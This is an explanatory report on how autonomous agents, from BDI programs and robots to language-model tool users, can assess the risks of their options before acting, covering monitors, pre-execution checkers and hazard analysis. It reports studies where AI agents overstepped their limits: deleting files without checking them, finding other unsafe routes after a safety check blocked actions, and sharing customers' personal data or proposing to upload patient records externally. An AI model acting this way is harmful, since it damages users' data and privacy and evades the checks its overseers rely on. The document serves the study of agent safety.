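# How an autonomous agent can assess the risks of its options before it acts

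## Agents, options and the deliberation cycle

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents include robots, planning programs, and language models connected to software tools. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent as a decision-maker in a closed loop: it observes its surroundings, chooses an action, acts, and then observes a world that its action may have changed.

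Some of those changes are hard to undo, so an agent should consider possible harm before it acts. For each option, it can estimate what harm could follow, how bad that harm would be and how likely it is. Where this assessment fits depends on how the agent gets from information to action.

### The belief-desire-intention loop

An influential account of that process comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work on practical reasoning. As *BDI Agent Architectures* (De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) summarises it, a reasoner first decides what state of affairs to bring about (deliberation) and then works out how to bring it about (means-ends reasoning). Computer scientists built software on this pattern and named it BDI after its three ingredients, beliefs, desires and intentions.

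Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which can be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the states it aims at, and intentions are the desires it has decided to pursue. These mental terms are labels for data. Rao and Georgeff (1995) point out in *BDI Agents* that a program's beliefs can be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions, so long as the program updates them after sensing. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) explain in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* that desires may conflict with one another, but intentions have to be consistent.

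An agent with these parts repeats a deliberation cycle. Versions of the cycle differ in detail, but the usual steps are easy to follow in OASIS, an air-traffic system that Rao and Georgeff describe. OASIS was on trial at Sydney airport in 1995 and had one software agent for each arriving aircraft.

1. The agent perceives: new data come in, such as a wind reading.
2. It updates its beliefs, reconciling the new data with what it has already stored.
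3. It generates options. For an aircraft agent these are flight paths between the aircraft's minimum and maximum speed and altitude.
4. It filters them. The aircraft agent keeps the paths that reach the airport at the desired time, and among those it prefers the best for fuel consumption and aircraft performance.
5. It commits to what is left, which becomes an intention.
6. It acts, carrying out the next step of the plan.
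7. It reconsiders, dropping intentions that it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

Commitment is the least obvious of these, since an agent could instead work out the best action afresh at every moment. Rao and Georgeff object that the world keeps changing while the agent calculates. Constant recalculation takes time the agent could spend acting, and the result may be out of date by the time it is ready. But an agent that never recalculates will carry on with a plan that has stopped making sense. OASIS takes a middle course. Its scheduling agent keeps to a landing sequence until all the aircraft have landed or until it finds that the next one cannot make its assigned time. A change in the wind is not enough by itself to make the agent recalculate, although classical decision theory would require it to.

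How often an agent reconsiders its plan is a design choice with its own literature. In Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), "cautious" agents reconsider at every opportunity and "bold" ones only after finishing the current plan. Earlier designers had fixed this policy in advance, but Schut and Wooldridge let the agent treat deliberation as one more action to choose. It stops to think when it expects the improvement over its current next step to outweigh the time lost. In the Tileworld, a simulated test environment, this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies. Assessing risk is a form of deliberation, so it also takes time, and an assessment made when the agent commits to a plan can be out of date by the time it acts.

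### Language models in a loop

Most recent agents are built around a large language model, and their loop is simpler to describe. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a request for a tool call, such as running a command, or a final message to the user, which ends the loop. After a request, the software carries out the tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* similarly defines an agent as a language model using tools in a loop, with feedback from the environment.

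Nowaczyk maps the older vocabulary onto this arrangement. Beliefs correspond to memory and the recorded state of the world, desires to goals and constraints, and intentions to active plans and tool calls. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares old and new agents, treats BDI as a conceptual tool for structuring these systems but accepts that language models do not have beliefs or desires in the human sense.

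The parts are less explicit, though. Nothing in the basic loop makes the model list several options before it requests a tool call. Codex has a planning tool, but it is only one of the tools the model can call. Codex also adds a message to the prompt about which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user before running a command. These general permission rules may stop a harmful command, but they include no estimate of what a particular command would do.

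### Options, hazards and risk

An option is an action or plan that the agent knows it could carry out now. In OASIS, an aircraft could often have met its arrival time by flying low at full speed, but this was not an option for the agent because the programmers had included only the most fuel-efficient trajectories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) uses an example, for another purpose, that illustrates the remaining terms. Someone throws a brick from a high building without checking whether anyone is below. A hazard is a way an option could lead to harm; here, the brick could hit a passer-by. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Likelihood is the probability, or a rougher rating of the chance, that taking the option leads to the harm. In this example, it depends a good deal on whether the street is busy.

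"Risk" is harder to define because people use it in several senses. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, distinguishes five common ones. Risk can mean an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of such an event, or the probability of such an event. In professional risk analysis, it usually means the expectation value, which is the event's probability multiplied by a measure of its severity. In decision theory, a decision is made "under risk" when the probabilities are known.

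From here on, the risk of an option means its possible harms, together with their severity and likelihood. This is close to the risk analyst's meaning but does not require multiplying severity by likelihood. A 1-in-10 chance of one death and a 1-in-100 chance of ten deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths. An agent can consider whether to treat them alike only if it has kept severity and likelihood separate.

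### Expected utility

Once an agent has estimates of outcomes and their probabilities, it needs some way to turn them into a choice. The orthodox answer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that act, and add up the results:

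EU(act) = sum over all outcomes of [probability of the outcome given the act × utility of the outcome]

Under the theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking the umbrella keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it behind has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

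A small change in the utilities can reverse this advice, even if the order of the outcomes stays the same. Suppose being dry with free hands is worth 8, being dry but encumbered 4, and getting wet 2. Leaving the umbrella then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the calculation now favours leaving it. To make this calculation, the agent needs to know how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as which is worse. This will matter when an agent has only labels such as "minor" and "serious" to work with.

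In principle, expected utility already accounts for harm, since a harmful outcome is just an outcome with a low utility. But the sum can include only the outcomes that a person or some part of the agent has identified, and each of them needs a probability.

### When the probabilities are not known

The agent often lacks those probabilities. Decision theorists separate decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, from decisions under uncertainty, where they are unknown or not known precisely enough. Some reserve "decision under ignorance" for cases with no information about the probabilities. Here the phrase also covers cases where the agent has only wide bounds on a probability, such as 10% to 40%.

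Hansson thinks that, strictly speaking, almost every real decision is a decision under uncertainty. The only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones, such as dice and coins that everyone takes to be fair. Treating a real decision as a decision under risk, with known probabilities, is usually a simplification, but often a sensible one. Engineers with long and well-documented experience of a component can reasonably treat its failure rate as known. An expert's guess about a new type of component deserves less confidence, even if it is equally precise.

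The agent also cannot consider every doubt in every decision. Hansson argues that people have to treat many uncertain beliefs as settled, at least provisionally, because nobody could reason with all of them open. Which beliefs they treat as settled depends on the stakes. He imagines opening a revolver, checking it carefully and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knows it is unloaded, but if somebody then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would refuse. He sees no inconsistency in this.

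Hansson writes about people, but the point also applies to software with limited time and memory. A stored belief may be good enough for assessing one option but not another. An agent that stores its beliefs only as true or false has no record of which ones it should reconsider when the stakes rise. Choosing without a trustworthy probability is a separate problem, discussed later, for which there are several competing rules.

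### No step for harm

Rao and Georgeff started from decision theory, using a decision tree with probabilities on the chance events and payoffs at the ends. They then reduced both to yes-or-no values, so that the agent either believes a proposition or does not, and either desires it or does not. They did this because good estimates of the probabilities and payoffs are often unavailable, and the resulting logic can still be useful without them. However, the simplified model has no natural way to represent a small chance of a very bad outcome.

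In Agiollo and Omicini's account, the filter between desires and intentions checks whether a desire is realistic and achievable, given the agent's beliefs. In the programming languages that de Silva and colleagues survey, each plan has a trigger and a condition on the agent's beliefs that must hold for the plan to apply. When several plans apply, the choice between them in many languages is arbitrary or follows the order in which the programmer wrote them.

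Some languages allow a more careful choice by letting the programmer attach priorities, deadlines or utilities to goals, and some agents can choose a plan by how often it has succeeded. Others check whether one intention will destroy the conditions that another depends on, but this check only looks for damage to the agent's own plans. A programmer could also write a safety condition into a particular plan, or reduce a utility to account for harm, but the programmer has then done the assessment beforehand. The standard cycle selects by goals, beliefs and sometimes priority, and has no step that works out what harm each option might do. Some later BDI designs, covered in the next section, add one.

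### An agent that needs disk space

The following sections use one invented example. An agent has to free storage space before a nightly job starts. It knows four ways to do this, and each has a benefit score on an arbitrary scale. The score measures only how well the option serves the agent's task and does not account for harm.

| Option | What the agent would do | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Delete an old-looking volume (a self-contained block of stored data) | 10 |
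| B | Archive the volume now and delete it a week later | 8 |
| C | Compress log files | 5 |
| D | Ask the volume's owner and wait for an answer | 3 |

The agent perceives that space is short, updates its beliefs and finds these four plans. If it ranks them by benefit, it picks A and deletes the volume. It would also pick A if it took the first applicable plan in its program and the programmer happened to have written A first.

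## Building a risk assessment into the cycle

The storage agent deletes the volume because it goes straight from finding its options to committing to one. A designer can add a risk step between the two, so that the agent assesses whole plans before it commits. The agent can also check each action just before carrying it out. Or it can have a standing goal, running in the background, to keep risk under a limit, and replan whenever risk exceeds that limit. Some agents combine these approaches.

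### Weighing possible futures

In an early BDI design, the agent assesses risks before it commits to a course of action. In Rao and Georgeff's *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991), the agent attaches probabilities and payoffs to its possible futures. Rao and Georgeff later reduced beliefs and desires to yes-or-no values.

The agent starts from a decision tree, in which some branches are its own choices and others are chance events. It makes a separate copy of the tree for each way the chance events could turn out, and assigns each copy the probability of that outcome. The only branches left in each copy are the agent's choices, and each path through them ends in a payoff. The agent then uses a decision rule to select the best plan, which becomes its intention.

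In their example, a politician called Phil sits in the House of Representatives. He can run for re-election, which he is sure to win, or run for the Senate, and he can commission an opinion poll before deciding. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300, keeping the House seat 200 and losing the Senate race 100.

Under the maximin rule, an agent chooses the option with the best worst case, so Phil runs for the House, which guarantees him 200. If he maximises expected value instead, he intends to take the poll, then run for the Senate if voters approve and for the House if they don't. If *p* is his chance of winning, a Senate race has an expected value of 100 × (1 − *p*) + 300 × *p*, which exceeds 200 only when *p* is above one half. The poll helps because its result can move *p* above or below one half.

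The tree contains only the options that remain at that point. Phil believes he could retire from politics, but he has no goal of retiring, so retirement never gets a payoff. If he already intended to run for the Senate, running for the House would drop out of the tree as well. This pruning saves time, which is why Rao and Georgeff want it, but it can remove the safest option before the agent has assessed any risks.

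A payoff also combines benefit and harm in one number, and the tree doesn't separately represent actions that would make a harm less likely. Later BDI designs treat risk more explicitly. For example, *Risk-aware Planning in BDI Agents*, by Killough, Bauters and colleagues, describes an agent that adjusts its risk aversion as its beliefs change. An earlier design represents risk in a separate part of the agent's model.

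### The Goal-Risk agent

Asnar, Giorgini and Zannone (2006), in *Reasoning about Risk in Agent's Deliberation Process*, observed that the BDI platforms of their day chose plans without any risk analysis. They added one to Jadex, a platform for building BDI agents, and used a reconnaissance drone as their example. The drone's risk model has three layers:

- The goal layer holds the drone's goals and the plans that could achieve them. Its main goal, investigating an enemy area, has four parts: choose a route, fly to the target, identify it and photograph it.
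- The event layer holds uncertain events that the drone cannot control, such as a storm or detection by radar.
- The treatment layer holds treatments, which are extra actions that make a harm less likely or less severe. Switching on a stealth mode makes radar detection less likely. Hibernating the system during a storm doesn't make the storm less likely, but it reduces the energy the drone loses to it.

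The model uses two grades of evidence instead of probabilities. One grades the evidence that a plan will succeed (or that an event will happen), and the other grades the evidence that it won't. Each can be full, partial or none. A 70% chance of success implies a 30% chance of failure, but neither of these grades determines the other. An agent can have partial evidence on both sides, or no evidence on either.

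Severity belongs to the link between an event and a goal, so one event can affect different goals in different ways. A heavy storm makes the drone burn more fuel, which works against its goal of saving energy, but it also makes land patrols less likely to spot the drone. A weak negative link passes on at most partial evidence of failure, while a strong one can pass on full evidence. A goal that needs all of its parts takes the weakest evidence of success and the strongest evidence of failure among them. Full evidence that the drone will not reach the target is therefore full evidence that the mission will fail, however good the drone's camera is.

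The designer sets one limit on cost, which for the drone means power, and another on risk. The agent then looks for a strategy as follows:

1. It generates the sets of plans that would achieve its main goals.
2. It takes one set and adds up the cost. If the cost is over the limit, it moves to another set.
3. It works out the risk, meaning the evidence that its main goals will fail. If this is within the limit, it adopts the set.
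4. If the risk is too high, it looks for treatments that would reduce it.
5. It works out cost and risk again with the treatments included. If both are now within their limits, it adopts the plans and treatments together.
6. Otherwise it returns to step 2 with another set.

### High flight, low flight and stealth

The drone can fly to its target at high or low altitude. Suppose, with invented figures, that the power limit is 10 units and the risk limit allows partial but not full evidence of mission failure.

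The agent first tries a set of plans with high flight, which costs 6 and passes the cost test. Suppose there is full evidence that radar will detect a drone at that height, and that detection has a strong negative link to reaching the target. Then there is full evidence that the mission will fail, so the set does not pass the risk test. Adding stealth mode costs another 3, for a total of 9, and lowers the evidence of both detection and failure to partial, so the agent adopts high flight with stealth. If stealth had cost 5, the total of 11 would have exceeded the cost limit, and the agent would have tried low flight next.

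These steps guarantee an acceptable strategy but not the best one, because the agent stops at the first strategy that passes. Suppose low flight costs 8 and has only partial evidence of failure without any treatment. It costs less than high flight with stealth and has the same risk grade, but the agent never examines it. Asnar and colleagues describe the chosen strategy as optimal as well as acceptable, but to find the optimal one, the agent would have to compare all the sets.

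The drone keeps assessing risk after it has committed to a strategy. It stores its limits on cost and risk, the likelihoods of events and the success rates of its plans as beliefs. When any of these change, it recalculates the cost and risk of its current strategy. It has a standing goal of keeping both below their limits, and if it fails to do so, it searches for a new strategy. Asnar and colleagues contrast this with an earlier drone agent that changed its plan only after the enemy had detected it.

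### What the design takes for granted

The search can take a lot of computation. An agent may use any combination of its treatments, so each additional treatment doubles the number of strategies to consider. One plan with three treatments gives eight strategies, and one plan with ten gives 1,024. The Jadex version also repeats the analysis every time several plans apply, even when it already has a strategy. Asnar and colleagues would rather run it once at the start and again only when the agent's beliefs change.

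The designer also has to build the risk model by hand, including every event, link and grade, before the drone takes off. If the designer forgets that ice can form on the wings, the drone will give a flight the same risk grade in freezing weather as in mild weather. The tests against the limits cannot correct for the omission, because they use only what is in the model.

Asnar and colleagues also assume that the search always finds an acceptable strategy. This is a large assumption for a drone over enemy territory. If every set of plans breaks a limit, the algorithm has no instruction for the drone to turn back, ask ground control or take the least risky option available.

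*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system for language-model agents that deals with part of this problem. Before each tool call, a second model reviews the agent's plan and returns "proceed", "update" or "refuse". "Update" sends the plan back with written feedback, and the second model then checks the agent's revised version. This is similar to adding a treatment, except that the agent has to work out the change itself instead of taking it from a list. The designer caps the number of attempts, and if no version passes, the run ends without the action.

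### Simulating each possible action

An agent can also predict harm by simulating the results of its actions. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a "consequence engine" built for a small wheeled robot. The engine simulates each action the robot could take next, including how other moving things nearby would respond, and scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can work without it.

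They explain the idea with a robot and a person who are both approaching a hole. The robot has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action with the least danger to the person. Here that action is "ahead right", which causes a minor collision that stops the person from falling.

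The consequence engine also scores standing still. A check of the proposed action alone would pass "ahead left" as safe for the robot and harmless in itself. The engine can identify the harm because it compares the options, including standing still. However, it predicts only one result for each action, so the table shows how severe each result is but not how likely. A nearly certain fall and a merely possible one would both score 10 if the simulation ended in a fall.

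The number of options an agent can test depends on computing time. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and restarted every half-second, which gave it 300 seconds of simulated time per round. That was enough to test about 30 actions, simulating each for 10 seconds. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later version on humanoid Nao robots that tested only a sample of the options.

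Winfield and colleagues tested the engine with a virtual hole and with other robots standing in for people. On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When they added one robot heading for the hole, the first robot always cut across its path and made it swerve away. Then they added a second endangered robot, placed so that both would reach the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, the first robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014).

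The rescuer had enough time to save one robot. In the failed runs it set off towards one, turned towards the other and reached neither, which Winfield calls dithering. The engine chose again every half-second with no memory of its previous choice, and it had no rule for choosing between two equally endangered robots. In BDI terms, it had no intention that committed it to the first rescue. A rule to finish whichever rescue it had started would probably have saved one robot more often. Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for picking between the two because they thought such a rule needed ethical as well as engineering grounds.

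The constant restarting was also useful, though, because it corrected an error in the simulation, which assumed that the other robots would travel in a straight line at a steady speed. They didn't quite do that. An agent that reassesses risk often will have more accurate estimates but may never finish anything, so it needs a rule for when a new estimate differs enough to justify changing course.

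These trials show that a simple robot can assess its options in real time with the help of an outside computer. The simulation ran on a laptop, and an external tracking system supplied the robots' positions. The researchers also had to build the model by hand. They programmed the arena and the hole in advance, and the robot could not have responded to an obstacle that was missing from the simulation.

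### What each position costs

An agent that assesses its whole plan before acting can reject or change it before anything irreversible happens. But this requires a complete plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that 15 used checks before execution. Most of these checks require a fixed workflow specified in advance, which a language model that requests one tool call at a time may not have.

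A check on each action just before execution works for these agents, but it cannot cover actions that the agent has not yet generated. It can also stop unsafe actions without producing a safe result. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a check blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. These figures come from a single study in a narrow setting and may not hold elsewhere, but an agent that learns only that one action is forbidden has no particular reason to choose a safe one next.

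To keep to a standing goal, an agent has to assess risks further ahead. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Walking out of the kitchen breaks no rule, but it makes a violation more likely. The paper's monitor learns from records of past runs how often the agent moves from one situation to another, and uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe. In the example, that probability is 0.86, below the required 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The agent can then turn the stove off before it leaves.

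In simulated household tasks, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. The calculation took under 50 milliseconds. Most of the work comes earlier, when experts have to define the situations and decide which count as unsafe, much as they did for the drone.

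The storage agent should do its main assessment before it commits to an option, while it can still compare deleting the volume (A) with the other three options. A check just before execution would cover only the request to delete, so it could block the deletion but not compare it with alternatives. Option B, archiving now and deleting in a week, is close to option A with risk treatments added, since the archive and the delay give someone time to catch a mistake. It also needs a second check before the deletion, because somebody may have started using the data during the week.

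### The same reasoner or a separate assessor

A builder can ask the agent's own model to think about risk as it works, or give the job to a separate component. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the first approach in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, using models from 2023 to early 2025. They collected 328 situations in which agents had taken risky actions. In one, an agent had to free up space on a nearly full disk and deleted files without checking whether they were important.

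When Tang and colleagues described such situations in general terms and asked whether the action was risky, every model answered correctly at least 98% of the time. When given the detailed record of a run, the models recognised the risk in 60% to 88% of cases. When they worked as agents in the same situations, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. The last range is a poor estimate of how often agents act safely in ordinary work, because the researchers had selected situations where agents had already gone wrong. The gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it is more informative, since all three tests used the same situations.

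Safety instructions in the prompt raised GPT-4o's rate of safe actions from 9% to 54%, with the agent still assessing its own actions. Adding a separate call to the same model, which restated the situation in general terms and then judged the proposed action, raised the rate to 72%. So a separate assessor does not have to be a different model. The extra call helped DeepSeek-R1 less, raising its rate from 69% to 78%. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before answering, as most of today's agents do, which suggests that separation may matter less for them, though this is only one model. All of these figures are somewhat uncertain because a language model scored the safety of the actions.

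A small, separate component is also easier to verify. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine as a filter that runs before the robot chooses. The filter keeps the actions least harmful to humans, then narrows these to the ones least harmful to the robot. The robot then picks the remaining action that takes it closest to its goal. They tested a simplified version, set on a five-by-five grid, with a model checker, a program that goes through every possible run of another program.

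They proved that if the robot detected a human in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human never fell into the hole. They could not prove that nobody would ever fall in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person. The proof also depends on accurate predictions. If the simulation wrongly shows an action to be safe, even a perfectly verified filter will let it through.

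A separate assessor also slows the agent down. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes an assessor that reviews every tool call. It took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the main agent, and would add about a minute to a 40-step task. A simpler model, Llama Guard 3, took only 0.15 seconds, but it returned only a verdict of safe or unsafe, without a reason that a person or the agent could use to fix the plan.

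### Which actions can skip the step

Many of an agent's actions are trivial, and assessing them all would waste time. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), on checking agents' actions before they run, accepts that a checker does not have to give a verdict on every action. It separates exact checks, where a failure means the action is definitely wrong, from comparisons with an imperfect reference, which produce all the false alarms. For instance, a request to delete a file that doesn't exist fails an exact check, but an agent can usually only guess whether an existing file still matters to someone.

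The same work points out that an agent can recover from the refusal of a valid action but may not recover from a harmful one. This is a reason to choose the exempt actions by how easily the agent could undo a mistake rather than by how unlikely a mistake seems, since judging that likelihood would require the estimate the agent is trying to skip.

A fixed list of exempt actions can miss a harmful plan made up of harmless steps. Reading a private file and looking up an address each change nothing, but together they may prepare a message that should never be sent. When the assessor checks a step that is not exempt, it therefore also needs the record of earlier steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a classifier to judge actions. This report covers the classifier's error rates later, with other tests of the risk step.

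The storage agent can list the volumes and read their sizes without a risk assessment, since neither action changes anything. Deleting a volume should always trigger an assessment, even if the volume looks old, because it may still be in use and the assessment gives the agent a chance to check.

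## Listing what could go wrong with each option

Before the storage agent can judge how bad or how likely a harm is, it has to identify the harm. It can compare its options with a list of dangerous actions, work backwards from possible harms, simulate each option, or ask a language model what might go wrong. Each method misses different harms, so many systems combine them.

### Lists of dangerous actions

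The quickest method is to look up each action in a list of types that often cause harm, such as deleting data or transferring money, which takes almost no time. If "delete" is on the list, the storage agent gets a warning about option A and the second half of option B.

But the agent would get the same warning for an empty volume as for one full of customer records. Compressing log files is unlikely to be on the list, so option C would pass without a check.

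Rules can be more precise if they cover where data goes. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes four kinds of rule for a calendar agent that moves clashing meetings and emails the people involved. A blocklist forbids some actions, such as putting private data in an email. A "mustlist" requires others, such as telling every attendee about a change. An allowlist lets safe actions through. The fourth kind requires the user to confirm doubtful or high-stakes actions. These rules are quick to apply, but somebody first has to label which data are private and which tools can send data outside.

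A list based on past incidents also misses whatever the records miss. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses language models to write hazard scenarios from voluntary aviation reports. It warns that such reports are biased towards hazards that people noticed and survived, and under-represent catastrophes. A list drawn from them could therefore be least complete for the most severe harms.

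### Working backwards from the harm

Another method is to start with a harm and ask what would have to happen for it to occur. Engineers often draw the answer as a fault tree, with the harm at the top and its causes branching out below. Some causes are enough on their own, and others matter only in combination. In the storage example, customers lose data only if the volume holds live data, the agent deletes the volume and nobody has a usable copy. The agent can then see what to check, and that option B helps by adding a copy.

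This harm can happen even when the disk and the delete command both work perfectly. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), fault trees deal mainly with broken components, but most accidents in complex software systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is designed to find these problems. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then looks for control actions that would create those hazards. The system can create a hazard by taking an action in the wrong circumstances, at the wrong time or for too long, or by not taking it at all.

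Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to their calendar agent. They list the people it affects and what each of them values, then turn each value into a possible loss, such as a leak for the user, who values privacy, or a late notice for attendees, who value prompt news. They then ask what the agent could do to cause each loss. For example, if a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, the agent might move the meeting and mention the appointment in its email to colleagues. The analysis also covers the agent failing to send an email, which a list of dangerous actions would miss.

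Software can check rules derived in this way. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the tools and had a program examine every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data when there were no rules, but found none once the rules were added. With the rules in place, the agent could still reschedule events and notify people.

The main drawback is that experts must spend time on the analysis before anyone uses the agent. Doshi and colleagues recommend the method for agents with narrow tasks, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. Analysts can also fail to think of some losses, just as the drone's event layer could omit ice on the wings.

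### Simulating the option

A simulation can reveal hazards that nobody has written down as rules. But the agent's world model, which it uses to predict the results of its actions, has to include the relevant parts of the world. A simulated file system would show that option A frees plenty of space, but it would show harm to customers only if it also included the programs that use the volume.

Other agents are especially hard to simulate. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) describes two robots approaching each other, each with a consequence engine like Winfield's. In about four runs out of five, they passed without difficulty, usually because one turned first. In the others, neither robot correctly predicted the other's turn, so they turned into each other's path at the same time and had to dodge again.

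Errors also build up as a simulation extends further ahead, and choosing between options can make their effect worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose an agent simulates 30 options, and some errors exaggerate danger while others hide it. If the agent picks the option that looks safest, it is more likely to pick one whose danger is hidden than one whose danger is exaggerated. The method therefore requires work to build the model and keep it accurate, as well as computing time.

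### Asking a language model

A language model can suggest hazards without a hand-built simulation. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to check the actions of agents that operate computers. The model receives the state of the screen, the proposed action, the task and a set of safety rules. It describes what the action would change immediately and what it might lead to later, then identifies any rules that these effects would break.

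In one SafePred example, an agent changes a computer's main Python version to make a project run. The project runs, but other services that depend on the old version break, and the user may have to reinstall the system. A check of only the immediate effects would probably miss this damage. SafePred has the model predict delayed effects directly, because errors accumulate when a model predicts a long series of screens one at a time.

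A plausible list of hazards may still leave out the important one. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew on 3,000 cases from the car industry and held back 1,000 of them to test nine language models. In every case, a car produced drive force that the driver had not requested, but the road, weather, speed and traffic varied. The models had to describe the hazardous event, its consequences and the people at risk. Another model then scored their answers from 0 to 1 by comparing them with those of safety engineers.

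When the prompt included three worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 for identifying the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for identifying the chain of events leading from the situation to the harm. The models often left out critical details of the situation, and asking them to write out their reasoning generally lowered their scores for the chain of events. The scores measure agreement with the engineers' answer, so a model may have lost marks for a different but valid hazard. Still, the low scores are consistent with the gap that Tang and colleagues found between general descriptions and detailed records.

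For the storage agent, a model might produce the warning that deletion can cause data loss, which is true of any deletion. A more useful warning would be that the billing system wrote to this volume yesterday. The model can produce that warning only if the agent gives it the volume's recent activity. Listing the risks also takes at least one extra model call, and often one for each option.

### What an action does and how it is described

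An assessor can also go wrong if it judges an action by its description instead of its effect. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the computer off for the night. In one version, a video editor is running and the computer warns of data loss. In the other, all work is saved and only a Windows update is running, which will resume when the computer next starts. The agent clicks "Shutdown anyway" both times, but the click is dangerous only in the first version.

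A harmful action can also sound routine. In *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a hospital assistant is summarising patient records while staff wait. To speed up the work, it proposes uploading the records to an external service, which would disclose them to an outside organisation.

Sometimes the user supplies the reassuring description. In another AURA-Eval scenario, a user wants to send a marketing agency a file of customers' names, personal email addresses and phone numbers. When the user asked the agent to check for sensitive data first, eight of nine models did not share the file straight away. In a second version, the user approved sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and was then unavailable. All nine models shared the file, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 still raised privacy concerns in its reasoning. The second version changed both the user's approval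 and the description, so the test cannot separate their effects, but most models repeated the user's phrase in their reasoning.

The combination of an instruction and a tool may also be dangerous. *SafeToolBench* (2025) therefore assesses the instruction, the tool call and the two together. In its example, a user asks an agent to download a medical report and send it to a group of colleagues. Both actions are ordinary, but here they would reveal private medical information. Similarly, an instruction to a robot may not mention a physical danger. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) groups its tests of household robots by how clearly the instruction reveals the hazard.

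To assess an action's effect, the agent needs to know what the action will change, who or what depends on the thing being changed, and who will have access to it afterwards. The storage agent can't learn any of this from its belief that the volume is "old-looking". A list of the programs using the volume would be more helpful.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, distinguish immediate hazards from those that build up over a series of actions. Their example of the second kind has three steps:

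1. The agent locates an internal file. Nothing has changed yet.
2. It moves the file to a workspace folder, as it might when preparing any document.
3. It creates a public sharing link, which exposes the confidential file.

People often create sharing links, so a checker that receives only a request to share a file from a workspace folder may not detect that the file came from somewhere private. To detect that, it needs a record of the earlier steps or a label that stays with the file when it moves.

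Doshi and colleagues propose a rule that information must keep privacy restrictions at least as strict as those on its source. The rule applies even when the original file never moves. For example, *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential file, summarizes it and emails the summary to someone outside. Under the rule, the summary should carry the same restrictions as the file.

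In 357 runs across 40 tasks, the importance of an early warning depended on the type of task. In communication tasks, an agent that had reached even a mildly risky state had an estimated 85% chance of breaking a safety rule within five steps. In technical tasks, the estimate stayed below 5% whatever state the agent had reached.

An early step can also remove a safe option. In the grid test by Dennis and colleagues, the robot's first move sometimes left it unable to reach a person. It always went to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, before anyone had moved and before it could detect a danger. That move harmed nobody, but it could leave the hole between the robot and a person who then needed help.

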